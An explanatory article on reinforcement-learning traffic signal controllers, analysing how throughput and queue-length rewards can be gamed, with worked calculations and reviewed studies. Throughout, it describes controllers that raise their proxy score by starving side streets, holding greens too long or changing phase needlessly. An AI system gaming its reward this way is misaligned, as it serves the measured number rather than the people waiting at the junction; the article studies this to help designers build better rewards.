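# Reinforcement learning for traffic signals and how throughput and queue rewards are gamed

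## How a traffic signal learns when to change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that later actions bring more reward. In traffic signal control, the action is choosing which vehicles get a green light, and the reward is a measure of how traffic is moving, such as the number of vehicles that got through or the length of the queues. Researchers have worked on this since the 1990s. In *Reinforcement Learning in Urban Network Traffic Signal Control*, Noaeen, Naik and colleagues collected 160 peer-reviewed articles published between 1994 and March 2020, leaving out studies of a single isolated junction.

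A road authority wants a junction that works tolerably for everyone who uses it, but no detector measures that. This goal is the true objective. Training instead increases a measurable number that stands in for it, called the proxy reward. Reward gaming occurs when a controller earns a high proxy reward through behaviour that serves the true objective badly. The opportunities for reward gaming depend first on basic facts about green time.

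### Green time at a four-arm junction

In this example, a main road running north–south crosses a side street running east–west, in a country that drives on the right. A movement is one path through the junction, such as southbound and straight on. A phase is a set of movements that get green together (British sources say "stage"). If right-turning traffic may go at any time, eight movements need a signal, four straight on and four turning left. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) pairs them into eight phases without conflicts. This example needs only two phases, one for the main road and one for the side street.

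When the signal changes from one phase to another, it shows yellow and then red on all sides, for a total of three to six seconds according to Wei and colleagues. The first drivers then have to react and pull away. The seconds at each change when hardly any vehicles can cross are called lost time. Once the queue is moving, it discharges at a nearly constant rate, called the saturation flow.

Suppose each change loses 5 seconds and a moving queue releases one vehicle every 2 seconds per lane, or 1,800 an hour. A 60-second cycle with two changes leaves 50 useful seconds, enough for 25 vehicles. The busiest lane of the main road and the busiest lane of the side street therefore share a capacity of 1,500 vehicles an hour. A 120-second cycle still loses only 10 seconds, so the shared capacity rises to 1,650 an hour, but red lights last much longer.

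Traffic engineers have long turned this trade into a formula. In its simplest form, Webster's method for an isolated junction sets

cycle length = total lost time ÷ (1 − V × h ÷ 3600),

where V is the hourly flow in the busiest lane of each phase, added up over the phases, and h is the number of seconds between discharging vehicles. With 1,000 vehicles an hour on the main road and 500 on the side street, V is 1,500 and the formula gives 60 seconds. The method then divides the useful green in proportion to flow, about 33 seconds to the main road and 17 to the side street. A shorter cycle would let the queues grow without end, and a longer one would raise the average delay. As V approaches 1,800 the answer runs off to infinity. Beyond that point the junction is oversaturated: more vehicles arrive than any signal plan can serve, and somebody has to lose.

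### Signals that follow written rules

The oldest method is fixed-time control, which repeats the same green times regardless of traffic. It needs no detectors, and the now-replaced first edition of the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* recommends it for closely spaced downtown junctions with regular traffic. In a 2006 leaflet, however, the British Department for Transport called permanent fixed-time operation "rarely satisfactory" because the delays frustrate drivers into disobeying the signal.

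Vehicle-actuated control adds detectors, typically wire loops in the road surface. A vehicle over a loop places a call for its phase. The running phase keeps its green as long as the gap between arriving vehicles stays within a set interval, called the passage time. When a longer gap appears, the phase "gaps out" and the green passes to another phase. If no such gap appears and another phase has a call, the running phase "maxes out" at a maximum green, which FHWA says limits the delay to every other movement. In semi-actuated control, only the side street has detectors, and the main road stays green until a call comes in. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), actuated control is the prevailing practice on real streets, but researchers often compare their learning controllers only with fixed-time plans.

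Adaptive systems recompute the timings as traffic changes. At the end of each cycle, SCATS (Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System) calculates the share of each green that had vehicles passing through it. It then estimates what that share would have been under each of several prepared plans, and picks the best plan for the next cycle. SCOOT (Split Cycle Offset Optimization Technique) adjusts the share of the cycle that each phase gets (the split), the length of the cycle, and the lag between the greens of neighbouring junctions (the offset). MOVA (Microprocessor Optimised Vehicle Actuation) is officially a form of vehicle actuation. It estimates whether a longer green would save the moving traffic more time than it would add to the delay of traffic held at red. British trunk roads have had a standard for MOVA since the Highways Agency's *All Purpose Trunk Roads MOVA System of Traffic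 Control at Signals* (1991).

An engineer wrote the rule in each of these systems, and an engineer can read it to see what the signal will do when, for example, one car is waiting on a side street at three in the morning.

### The learning controller

A learning controller replaces the written rule with a function that it fits to its own experience. *Back to Basics* (Kanis, Samson and colleagues, 2021) describes a clear example, which was built at the University of Amsterdam and the city's technology office and tested on simulated junctions with recorded traffic from Hangzhou.

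The controller's state is the information it observes. In the fullest version, this consists of the number of vehicles waiting in each lane, the number approaching, the average distance and speed of those approaching, and the current phase. The controller has no information about anything else, such as a pedestrian at the kerb or vehicles queued beyond the sensors' range.

Some controllers choose the length of the next green or how to divide the next cycle. The two most common designs are simpler. In a "keep or change" design, the controller either extends the current phase or moves to the next one in a fixed order. In a free-order design, it can switch to any phase. Kanis and colleagues tested both, and the free order gave shorter average travel times at all five junctions, for example 100 seconds rather than 142 at one of the busier ones. However, a free-order controller can alternate between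 two busy phases and never serve a third, a problem that average travel time barely reflects. A fixed order prevents this as long as the controller keeps changing phases, though it can still hold one green for too long.

The reward in this controller is the negative of the total number of queuing vehicles, so a higher reward means shorter queues. The controller maximises the sum of all future rewards, not just the next one. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1, once for every decision between it and the present. At 0 only the immediate reward counts, as Noaeen and colleagues explain, and at 1 the distant future counts in full. If a controller decides every 5 seconds, a reward one minute away is twelve decisions off, so it keeps 28% of its weight at a discount factor of 0.9 and 89% at 0.99. Because a change of phase loses time immediately and its benefits come over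 the following minute, a low discount factor makes any controller less likely to change phase.

Deep Q-learning is the most common way to do the fitting. A Q-value is an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if the controller takes a given action in a given state, and "deep" means that a neural network supplies the estimate. One pass through the loop, with invented numbers, goes like this:

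1. The controller reads the state. The main road has green and is nearly empty, and nine vehicles stand in the side street.
2. The network returns a Q-value for each phase: −66 for staying with the main road, −60 for switching to the side street. The controller takes the higher value and switches. Now and then it picks a phase at random instead, because otherwise it would never find out that it had underrated one.
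3. The simulator moves the traffic forward and returns a reward of −9 and a new state.
4. The controller stores the old state, the action, the reward and the new state in a replay memory.
5. The algorithm draws a random batch from that memory and computes a target for each item: the reward plus the discount factor times the best Q-value available in the new state. If that best value is −50 and the discount factor 0.9, the target is −9 + 0.9 × (−50) = −54.
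6. The network had predicted −60. Training shifts its internal weights a little so that the next prediction for this situation falls nearer to −54.

A second, slowly updated copy of the network supplies the −50, which keeps the target from changing abruptly with every adjustment. Kanis and colleagues also paused the controller during the yellow seconds, when no decision has any effect, and credited the rewards from those seconds to the decision that caused them. This cut training time by about a third.

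The algorithm would treat a reward of −9 the same way whatever the number counted, because nothing in the loop refers to travel, fairness or people.

### Why training takes place in a simulator

Nobody wants to run this process on a live street, because the learner makes random choices in the second step and has to try bad timings to discover that they are bad. Past records are a poor substitute, as Wei and colleagues point out, because existing signals follow set plans and so leave little evidence of what other plans would have done. The amount of experience needed is another obstacle. The replay memory in Kanis and colleagues' controller holds 360,000 steps, which is at least 100 hours of junction time at a maximum of one decision per second.

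Researchers build a copy of the junction in software and let the controller practise there. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 recent papers on networks of traffic signals that learn. Of these, 25 used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, and 10 used CityFlow, a simulator written for this kind of research. After training, the controller needs only the state, not the reward, and it keeps whatever behaviour it learned from the reward.

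A controller can perform much worse outside the simulator it was trained in. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one simulated environment and tested them in a second that stood in for the real world, introducing one mismatch at a time. They added noise to detectors or broke them, changed how drivers behave, and delayed the signal's response to the controller's requests. Every kind of mismatch made the results worse, and response delays of 20 to 60 seconds did the most damage. Performance also fell when the researchers scored controllers trained on their usual reward against a hidden one, which could include carbon dioxide and near-collisions that the training environment did not compute. Because the second environment is also software and contains no pedestrians, the sizes of these losses are little evidence of what would happen on an actual street.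 The hidden objective is still a fair model of an authority's position, because an authority also cares about things that its simulator leaves out.

### What the reward can be

Most researchers want to reduce average travel time, but few use it as the reward. The controller gets a vehicle's travel time only when the trip ends. By then, several signals have each made many decisions, and the controller has no good way to tell which ones helped. Travel time also depends on the road's free-flow speed and on the driver's destination, which the signal seldom knows, and it is hard to measure outside a simulator. Designers therefore use substitutes that they can measure seconds after each decision.

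| Reward | Formula at each decision |
|---|---|
| Throughput | + vehicles that cleared the junction since the last decision |
| Queue length | − sum of stopped vehicles over all approach lanes |
| Waiting time | − sum of the time each vehicle has been standing |
| Delay | − sum over vehicles of (time taken so far − time the same distance takes at free speed) |
| Change in delay | total delay at the last decision − total delay now |
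| Average speed | + mean over vehicles of (speed ÷ speed limit) |
| Pressure | − (vehicles upstream − vehicles downstream), summed over movements |

Studies define the terms in these formulas differently. One group counts a vehicle as waiting when it moves at less than 0.1 metres a second, and others only when its position does not change. Some measure waiting time from when the vehicle last moved and others from when it entered the network, so creeping forward by one car length resets the waiting time only under the first definition. Pressure also has at least two definitions. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) defines it as the queues entering the junction minus the queues leaving it, while Wei and colleagues describe a sum of absolute differences, one for each movement. When the exits hold more vehicles than the entrances, the first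 version gives the controller a positive reward and the second penalises it.

Queue length is the most common reward. Zhang and colleagues count eleven papers in their text, and twelve in their table, that use it alone. Many of the others use a weighted sum of several quantities, up to six in one formula. Wei and colleagues are sceptical of weighted sums because small changes in the weights can produce very different controllers, and nobody has a principled way to choose the weights. Only two of the 44 papers included pedestrians in the reward.

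### When a high score is gaming

We can call a score misleading only if we know what it was meant to measure. Wei and colleagues describe the aim of signal control as the safe and efficient movement of vehicles. *General principles of traffic control by light signals. Part 4 of 4*, a leaflet the Department for Transport has since withdrawn, gives the purpose as separating conflicting traffic in a "safe, efficient and equitable manner". The researchers' description omits "equitable", which matters a great deal for a side street. The Hong Kong Transport Department (2023) lists reducing delay under heavy flows, especially for traffic on minor roads, among its reasons for installing signals, so a signal that never serves the minor road does not fulfil part of its purpose.

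According to Kanis and colleagues, a controller that maximises its reward must thereby also achieve what its designers wanted. Reward gaming happens when a reward doesn't meet this requirement and the controller finds a way to increase it without achieving that goal. For example, a controller rewarded for each vehicle that passes might leave three cars waiting in a side street for an hour because the main road is never empty. Gaming requires no intention or knowledge of the true objective, only a controller that is good at increasing its reward.

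Two other kinds of bad signal look much the same to drivers. One is a controller that failed to learn. Kanis and colleagues retrained an earlier design, LIT, whose only inputs were the number of vehicles in each lane and the current phase. At one Hangzhou junction, its average travel time was 96 seconds in the hour of traffic they used to select the best version, but 842 seconds in a different hour, when a fixed-time plan managed 613. LIT's reward was queue length, which moved in step with travel time in these simulations. Its reward must therefore have collapsed too, so this was not a case of gaming.

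A controller may also do what the authority asked when somebody dislikes the request. Zhang and colleagues penalise their controller for each delayed person, counting bus passengers and pedestrians as well as people in cars. If a driver alone in a car waits longer so that a full tram can pass, the controller has met the objective as written. The driver may have a good complaint, but it is about policy and should go to the authority.

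Behaviour therefore counts as gaming if it scores well on the proxy, serves the true objective worse than a reasonable alternative would, and gets its high score by causing harm that the reward leaves out.

The second part of the test needs a fair comparison. A learning controller that beats a badly chosen fixed-time plan may still treat the side street worse than the ordinary actuated signal it would replace, where a maximum green limits how long anyone waits. The third part is the hardest to establish. The most direct way is to add the missing cost to the reward and determine, by calculation or retraining, whether the same behaviour still scores best. If it does not, omitting that cost was producing the behaviour. The losses that Al Rafi and colleagues measured under their hidden objective meet the second part but leave the third open, because a controller can do badly on an objective it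 was not trained on without exploiting a gap in its reward.

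## Rewarding the number of vehicles that get through

With a throughput reward, the controller earns one point for each vehicle that clears the junction. A detector at each stop line is enough to count them, both on the street and in a simulator. In their list of studies by type of reward, Wei and colleagues include six that use throughput. They also list all six under queue length or waiting time, so few researchers seem to have trusted the count on its own. Wei and colleagues argue that raising throughput helps to reduce total travel time, especially on congested roads, but whether it does depends on how close the junction is to its capacity.

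### Below capacity, every controller gets the same count

Every vehicle that arrives at a junction either leaves or is still there. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential*, write this for a single second:

vehicles present now = vehicles present a second ago + arrivals − departures.

Adding up the seconds of a whole day gives

departures = arrivals − growth in the number of vehicles present.

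If a controller keeps the queues bounded, their growth never exceeds some fixed number of vehicles, while total arrivals keep rising. Its long-run throughput therefore equals the arrival rate, however it times the signals.

Suppose 400 vehicles arrive each hour, and on average 5 are waiting under one controller and 50 under another. By Little's law, the average wait is the average number waiting divided by the arrival rate, so it is 45 seconds under the first controller and seven and a half minutes under the second. But over a day, the second controller passes perhaps 45 fewer vehicles out of 9,600.

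Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, simulated a junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road using traffic volumes from sensors in the road. In 24 hours, fixed-time control passed 36,223 vehicles with an average delay of 50.7 seconds, actuated control passed 36,227 with a delay of 41.5 seconds, and a learning controller passed 36,228 with a delay of 27.2 seconds. The counts were nearly equal because all three controllers eventually served every vehicle that arrived, so demand set the limit, not the junction's capacity as Alsaqabi suggests.

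Genders and Razavi (2016), in *Using a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control*, had found the same pattern ten years earlier. They compared two learning controllers at a simulated four-arm junction. One had a deep network that received the position and speed of vehicles near the stop line, and the other had a small network that received only the number queuing on each approach. The deep network passed 2,456 vehicles per 75-minute run and the small one 2,452, a negligible difference when both totals varied by about 250 from run to run. Yet the deep network cut the average travel time by 20%, from 197 to 157 seconds, and the average queue from 33 vehicles to 13. (Genders and Razavi give the fall in queues as 66%, although the rounded figures come to 61%.)

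Both controllers had learned from the change in delay, so the comparison did not test a throughput reward. Genders and Razavi recommended testing one because throughput was the only measure on which the two controllers tied. The tie was a reason to expect little from such a reward, since a controller that learns only from the vehicle count gets little feedback if that count barely changes when queues fall by more than half.

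The discount factor helps a little, because a vehicle that leaves a minute later earns slightly less. When all decisions are equally far apart, the equation above leads to an exact result:

discounted departures = constant − (1 − γ) × discounted number of vehicles present,

where γ is the discount factor and the constant depends only on the arrivals and the starting queue. In theory, then, the policy with the highest discounted throughput is also the one that keeps the fewest vehicles at the junction.

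In practice, a throughput reward changes little when a controller improves. Alsaqabi's learning controller kept about 11 vehicles in the queue, compared with 21 under fixed-time control. With a decision every 5 seconds and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted count of departures would be about 210, and the better controller would score roughly 10 points more. With a discount factor of 0.999, the difference would still be about 10, but the total would be about 2,100. A penalty on the number of vehicles in the queue would nearly halve for the same improvement. A small difference in reward doesn't always stop a controller from learning, though. Yan and colleagues tried both kinds of reward and found that throughput gave more stable learning, with less variation between training runs.

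### Beyond capacity, the count favours long greens

The counts begin to differ when some controllers can no longer keep up with traffic. In *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a junction near Seoul where the controller could change the lane markings as well as the signal. In light traffic, all the methods passed between 0.72 and 0.74 vehicles a second. In heavy traffic, fixed-time control passed at most 1.08, a controller that learned only the signal 1.20, and the controller that also changed the markings 1.43. Fixed-time control therefore passed over 400 fewer vehicles an hour than the learned signal controller, and those vehicles must have joined a growing queue. Wei and colleagues are right in this case that passing more vehicles prevents delay.

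Once a junction is oversaturated, though, the easiest way to raise the count is to change phase less often. At the four-arm junction described earlier, doubling the cycle to 120 seconds raised capacity from 1,500 to 1,650 vehicles an hour, and a signal that never changes would pass 1,800.

This works only while the road with the green light still has a queue. If traffic arrives on the main road faster than the road can discharge it, the queue never clears, and keeping that road green permanently gives the highest count. Yan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a junction with saturated north–south roads and lighter east–west traffic.

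If neither road is that busy but their combined traffic exceeds the junction's capacity, the greens grow longer instead. Suppose 0.3 vehicles a second arrive on each road and a queue discharges at 0.5 a second. While the main road has green for 60 seconds, 18 vehicles collect on the side street. Clearing them and the new arrivals takes 90 seconds, because the queue shrinks by only 0.2 vehicles a second. Clearing the main road then takes 135 seconds. Each green is one and a half times as long as the one before, so the tenth lasts 38 minutes. On a real street, queues would block the junctions behind them well before that.

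### One car on the side street

Starvation can also occur at a junction with plenty of spare capacity. In an illustrative example, 0.3 vehicles a second arrive on the main road, a queue there discharges at 0.5 vehicles a second, and one car is waiting on the side street. Giving that car a green light stops the main road for 10 seconds, including the time lost to both signal changes.

| Seconds since the decision | Departures if the main road keeps its green | Departures if the car is served | Difference |
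|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 8.5 | +1 |

After 10 seconds the controller has gained one departure and lost three. The main road then discharges its short queue faster than new traffic arrives, so the controller makes up the lost departures by 20 seconds. By 25 seconds the queue has gone and the controller is permanently one vehicle ahead. Serving the car therefore earns more reward overall, but a controller will favor it only if it gives enough weight to rewards 20 seconds away. If the car crosses 5 seconds after the decision, the break-even discount factor is about 0.97 per second, or 0.85 per decision for a controller that decides every 5 seconds.

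Below that value, the controller leaves the car waiting. The result is the same after a minute or an hour, because a car is worth one point however long it has waited. In real traffic, a gap on the main road or a few more cars on the side street would eventually change the result, but a driver who is alone on the side street keeps waiting as long as the main-road traffic stays steady.

A higher discount factor doesn't help when the main road has a permanent queue. The same 10 seconds then prevent 5 departures and add 1. The main road was already releasing vehicles as fast as it could, so it never makes up the loss, and serving the car lowers the score at any horizon.

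Yan and colleagues made long waits count in the reward, which comes close to testing whether this is reward gaming. For each vehicle that got through, the controller earned the vehicle's travel time raised to a power η, which they call the equity factor. At η = 0 the reward is the plain count. At η = 0.25 a vehicle that took 16 times as long counts double, and at η = 1 a vehicle's points are proportional to its travel time. They trained controllers with each of these three values in SUMO. At the end of each run, they measured how long the remaining vehicles had been at the junction. The plain count did better than η = 1 in light traffic. In dense traffic of 4,500 to 5,500 vehicles an hour, η = 1 did better, as one would expect if controllers trained on the plain count were leaving some lanes unserved. A value of 0.25 gave the best results across the whole range of traffic.

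The choice of measure matters because average travel time can look excellent even when some vehicles never get a green light. If a controller never changes phase, vehicles on the green road have very short trips, while the others never finish theirs and so are left out of the average. Yan and colleagues noticed this with some of their half-trained controllers.

Large values of η create another way to game the reward, because a car is worth more the longer it waits. With η = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 per second, a car that has been at the junction for 10 seconds earns 10 points if it leaves now and 0.99 × 11 ≈ 10.9 if it leaves a second later. Delaying a lone car increases the discounted reward until the car has been there for 99 seconds. Yan and colleagues derived an upper limit on η to prevent this. The incentive to delay cars may also partly explain why η = 1 did worse in light traffic,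 though they attribute that to equity mattering less when queues are short.

### The Manchester comparison

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough comparison of rewards at a single junction. It uses a SUMO model of a real four-arm junction in Greater Manchester, calibrated with three and a half months of flow and journey-time data from cameras. The model includes only vehicles. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, 2020) later added pedestrians.

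The controller, which its developers have since used on real traffic, chose between a phase for the main road and one for the side roads. Once a phase had run for its minimum green time, the controller could extend it by 0.6 seconds at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions. The discount factor was 0.8 per decision. For each of twelve rewards, the researchers trained the controller ten times, on traffic that grew from light to oversaturated, and kept the best result.

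The tests covered three levels of demand, with 100 simulated scenarios at each. Low demand was 1,714 vehicles an hour, medium was 2,117 (close to saturation), and high was 2,400 (slightly more than the junction can serve). The two rule-based controllers used for comparison were System D, a common British form of vehicle actuation, and one that always served the longest queue.

Average waiting time per vehicle, in seconds:

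| Reward or rule | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | 6.59 ± 0.46 | 8.97 ± 1.27 | 16.21 ± 5.07 |
| Queue length, squared | 6.35 ± 0.53 | 8.56 ± 1.26 | 16.22 ± 5.08 |
| Change in queue length | 6.47 ± 0.41 | 8.96 ± 1.59 | 18.87 ± 5.07 |
| Waiting time | 6.64 ± 0.52 | 11.88 ± 3.39 | 26.27 ± 4.61 |
| Waiting time ÷ demand | 6.70 ± 0.46 | 9.60 ± 1.66 | 17.68 ± 4.95 |
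| Change in waiting time | 7.15 ± 0.81 | 16.59 ± 4.95 | 29.21 ± 3.67 |
| Delay | 6.79 ± 0.42 | 9.23 ± 1.15 | 15.84 ± 4.36 |
| Delay ÷ demand | 6.59 ± 0.46 | 8.97 ± 1.27 | 16.21 ± 5.07 |
| Change in delay | 8.27 ± 1.48 | 13.48 ± 4.04 | 22.54 ± 5.54 |
| Average speed | 6.24 ± 0.39 | 8.61 ± 1.07 | 14.95 ± 3.40 |
| Average speed × demand | 6.13 ± 0.44 | 8.22 ± 1.24 | 14.33 ± 4.97 |
| Throughput | 28.02 ± 9.36 | 51.16 ± 7.23 | 55.72 ± 7.02 |
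| Vehicle actuation | 8.70 ± 0.62 | 14.76 ± 1.69 | 27.9 ± 6.05 |
| Longest queue first | 6.32 ± 0.51 | 9.51 ± 1.87 | 21.33 ± 5.77 |

The throughput reward came last at all three levels, by a wide margin. Vehicles waited four to six times as long as they did under the best reward, which multiplied average speed by an estimate of demand and has weaknesses of its own. Throughput was also the only reward that did worse than vehicle actuation at every level. The researchers kept the best of ten attempts, so bad luck in training is unlikely to explain the result.

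Some smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The figures for queue length and for delay divided by demand are identical to the last digit, probably because of a copying error. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best training run using the same scenarios they report results for, which makes the learning controllers look slightly better against the written rules. Neither problem comes close to explaining a wait of 28 seconds when most rewards gave 6 or 7.

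### What the Manchester controller may have been doing

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues published the waits but not the behaviour that produced them, so their results don't show whether the controller starved a side street, as in the worked example. They left the throughput reward out of their graphs because it had performed so poorly.

A rough calculation suggests that the side roads were not permanently starved. If the test runs lasted 30 minutes, as the training runs did, and the side roads never got a green, vehicles there would have waited 15 minutes on average by the end of the run. The overall mean could then be 28 seconds only if about 3% of the traffic came from the side roads, but the researchers describe demand there as significant. Starvation would still be possible if the average left out vehicles that could not get onto a full side road, or if the controller held each green for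 a long time but eventually changed it.

The timing of the rewards suggests a different explanation. The controller receives one reward per decision, and decisions vary in length. An extension lasts 0.6 seconds, while a phase change lasts for the changeover and the minimum green that follows. Every vehicle that crosses in that time counts toward a single reward. Throughput is the only one of the twelve rewards that adds up positive points over the whole decision.

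Suppose one lane on each road has a permanent queue, a changeover takes 5 seconds and the minimum green is 7 seconds. A 0.6-second extension earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. With a discount factor of 0.8, extending for ever is worth 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5. A change earns 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 points, and changing at every opportunity is worth 3.5 ÷ 0.2 = 17.5. The controller would therefore change phase as often as the rules allow. This would raise the discounted reward more than tenfold but cut the junction's flow from 0.5 vehicles a second to 0.29.

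Yan and colleagues identified this flaw in the same year: a controller that changes phase can collect points during the yellow and red seconds with no extra discount. They correct this by discounting per second instead of per decision. Without the correction, their controllers struggled to learn a good policy in both light and dense traffic, with or without the equity factor. They used a different junction and learning algorithm, so their results support the explanation but don't confirm it for Manchester.

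The flaw may also have affected Alsaqabi's junction, with the opposite effect on the signal. The controller there chooses only the length of each green, from 15 to 60 seconds, and the phases come in a fixed order, so every phase gets a green. A version trained on throughput alone had an average delay of 76.6 seconds, compared with 49.1 for fixed-time control and 41.9 for actuated control.

Alsaqabi concludes that a controller without any measure of congestion has no useful basis for dividing the green. A simpler possible explanation is that the controller always chose the longest green. With about 0.42 vehicles arriving per second, a 60-second green and its yellow yield 26 points per decision, while a 15-second green yields fewer than 8. Four phases of 63 seconds make a 252-second cycle, in which a driver arriving at a random moment would wait an average of 73 seconds for a green, plus a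 little for the queue ahead. That total is close to the delay Alsaqabi measured. Greens halfway between the limits would give a wait of only about 48 seconds. This explanation is an inference, because Alsaqabi plotted the green times for the full reward but not for this version.

The remaining possibility for Manchester is that the algorithm failed to learn. The same algorithm with the same discount factor learned well from most of the other rewards, so the set-up worked, but the throughput reward may have provided too weak a learning signal. A record of the green times would probably be enough to identify the cause. Long greens on the main road would indicate starvation, and a string of minimum greens would indicate needless changes. If the patterns differed widely across the ten training runs, failed learning would be the most likely cause.

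### How later studies use throughput

*LightSim* (2026), which introduces a fast traffic-signal simulator, compares six rewards and also finds the throughput reward the worst at controlling queues. The total queue penalty was 41,435 with the throughput reward, 25,099 with a queue reward and 16,762 with a pressure reward. All the controllers in its learning tests passed about 3,540 vehicles an hour, so this junction was also below capacity.

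Kang and colleagues base the reward only on whether throughput rose or fell. Every 20 seconds, their controller gets +1 if more vehicles crossed than in the previous 20 seconds, −1 if fewer did, and 0 if the number was the same. They report that this worked better than using the performance measures directly.

This reward can also be gamed, at least in theory. A controller that passes 8 vehicles in every interval earns nothing. One that repeatedly passes 2, 4, 6 and then 8 earns +1 three times and −1 once each time through the sequence, although it averages only 5 vehicles per interval. Kang and colleagues' controller shows no sign of having learned this. In heavy traffic it passed 1.43 vehicles a second, compared with 1.45 for an optimisation method that the researchers re-ran whenever traffic volumes changed. They did not test oversaturated traffic, where the incentive to hold one green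 would be strongest.

Other rewards combine throughput with a measure that gets worse when vehicles wait. *GuideLight* (2024) describes a weighted sum of throughput, queue length, the share of each green that vehicles use, and a penalty for differences in that share between phases. A simulator can always supply queue lengths, but a real junction may measure only flow. The queue term is included so that the controller learns during training to avoid long queues that it may be unable to observe later.

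Alsaqabi's full reward weights throughput, a queue penalty and a waiting-time penalty equally, after scaling the penalties down. Averaged over normal traffic and traffic 15% lighter and heavier, the delay was 27.8 seconds with the full reward, 30.7 seconds with throughput and only the queue penalty, and 32.7 seconds with throughput and only the waiting-time penalty. The controller did worse than a fixed-time plan when rewarded only for throughput, but adding either penalty was enough to make it do better than actuated control.

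## Rewarding short queues

With a queue reward, the controller loses one point at each decision for every vehicle standing on the approaches. This avoids the main weakness of the throughput reward, because better timings shorten queues even at a junction that already serves every arriving vehicle. There is also a mathematical argument that short queues and short trips are equivalent.

### Why short queues mean short trips

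The argument starts from Little's law, which gave the average waits in the throughput example above:

average number of vehicles present = arrival rate × average time each vehicle spends there.

A vehicle that spends 45 seconds at the junction is counted 45 times, once per second, so the sum of the counts equals the total time all vehicles spend there. The controller cannot change how many vehicles arrive, so it can only reduce the number present by getting them through sooner. Little's law holds in the long run as long as the queues don't grow without limit and the count includes every vehicle.

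Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, apply the same bookkeeping to stopped vehicles. They follow N vehicles from the moment the first arrives until the last one leaves, τ seconds later, and obtain

average travel time = τ × average queue ÷ N + travel time at free speed.

If 600 vehicles pass in an hour and the average queue is 6, each vehicle waits 36 seconds on average. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a controller with the shortest average queue also gives the shortest average travel time.

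Zheng and colleagues' derivation requires a discount factor of 1 and assumes that a vehicle either stands still or drives at free speed. It also assumes that all N vehicles get through, which excludes cases where some wait forever. It treats τ as a constant, although τ depends on the signal. If one car is still waiting after all the others have left, the average queue falls while the total time lost rises. The sum of the queues, which the controller receives as its reward, does not have this fault.

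### The evidence for a plain queue reward

Zheng and colleagues tested the idea in SUMO with LIT, the controller that Kanis and colleagues later retrained. They used recorded traffic from twelve junctions, five in one Chinese city, three in another and four on Lankershim Boulevard in Los Angeles. LIT had the lowest average travel time at all twelve. At one Los Angeles junction it averaged 42 seconds, compared with 90 for the next best method and 350 for a fixed-time plan. The margins were often smaller. At one junction in the first Chinese city, LIT averaged 58 seconds, compared with 62 for Webster's formula. On perfectly even traffic, where the formula should be optimal, LIT almost exactly matched it.

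Two of the three rival learning controllers used a weighted sum of several measures as their reward. One combined delay and waiting time with penalties for jams, emergency stops and flickering signals. Zheng and colleagues object that nothing connects such a sum to travel time. They also object to the sensitivity to weights already described, which they demonstrate with waiting time and queue length. However, these rivals also received different information than LIT did, so the reward alone may not explain their longer travel times.

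A better test changed only LIT's reward. On even traffic of 550 vehicles per lane per hour, the average travel time was 31.7 seconds with queue length as the reward and 33.2 with the number of vehicles present. It was 40.0 seconds with queue length plus delay, although the researchers had tuned the weights, and 105.6 with delay alone. The last result is odd because delay and time spent in a queue are identical in their derivation. Either the delay reward in the experiment behaved differently from the delay in the theory, or the controller failed to learn from it.

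LIT also kept learning during the tests. When Zheng and colleagues switched this off, the junction jammed after traffic rose abruptly at about seven one evening. Setting the discount factor to 0 made travel times clearly worse, as expected, because the argument for rewarding short queues requires a factor of 1.

All of these results are averages, and a few very long waits barely affect an average. Relaxing the conditions of the argument one at a time shows when a queue reward produces such waits.

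### When the sensor sees only the first few cars

Suppose the sensor on the side street can count only the cars nearest the stop line. A wire loop that detects whether a car is present, for example, counts at most one. The illustrative calculation below uses the same main road as before, where 0.3 vehicles arrive and 0.5 leave the queue each second while it discharges.

Serving the side street stops the main road for 10 seconds. Three vehicles queue on the main road and take another 15 seconds to clear. On a graph of queue length against time, the queue forms a triangle 25 seconds wide and 3 vehicles high, with an area of 37.5 vehicle-seconds. If the controller loses one point per standing vehicle per second, it loses D = 37.5 points for the interruption.

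On the side street, a cars arrive each second and the sensor counts at most K of them. As an approximation, treat the cars as a fluid that flows in steadily, and suppose the controller clears the side street every T seconds. Until the count reaches its limit, the average penalty per second is

D/T + aT/2.

The first term is the cost of the interruptions and the second is the average side-street queue. This sum is smallest at T = √(2D/a). If T is longer than K/a, the count spends part of the time stuck at K, and the average penalty becomes

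K + (D − K²/(2a)) / T.

Never serving the side street loses K points a second, because the count stays at its limit. If D is greater than K²/(2a), the term in brackets is positive, so the loss is greater than K for every finite T. Shorter intervals are no better, so the best policy is to leave the side street on red permanently.

When a = 0.02, or one car every 50 seconds, the threshold with K = 1 is 25. This is less than 37.5, so the best policy never serves the side street. Counting one more car (K = 2) raises the threshold to 100, and the best policy then serves the side street about every 61 seconds.

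The fluid model allows fractions of a car, though, which matters when K is so small. With whole cars, the threshold becomes K(K + 1)/(2a), which is 50 for K = 1. The controller in the example would then serve every car as it arrives. Each interruption loses 37.5 points but saves 50, because it leaves the sensor empty for an average of 50 seconds.

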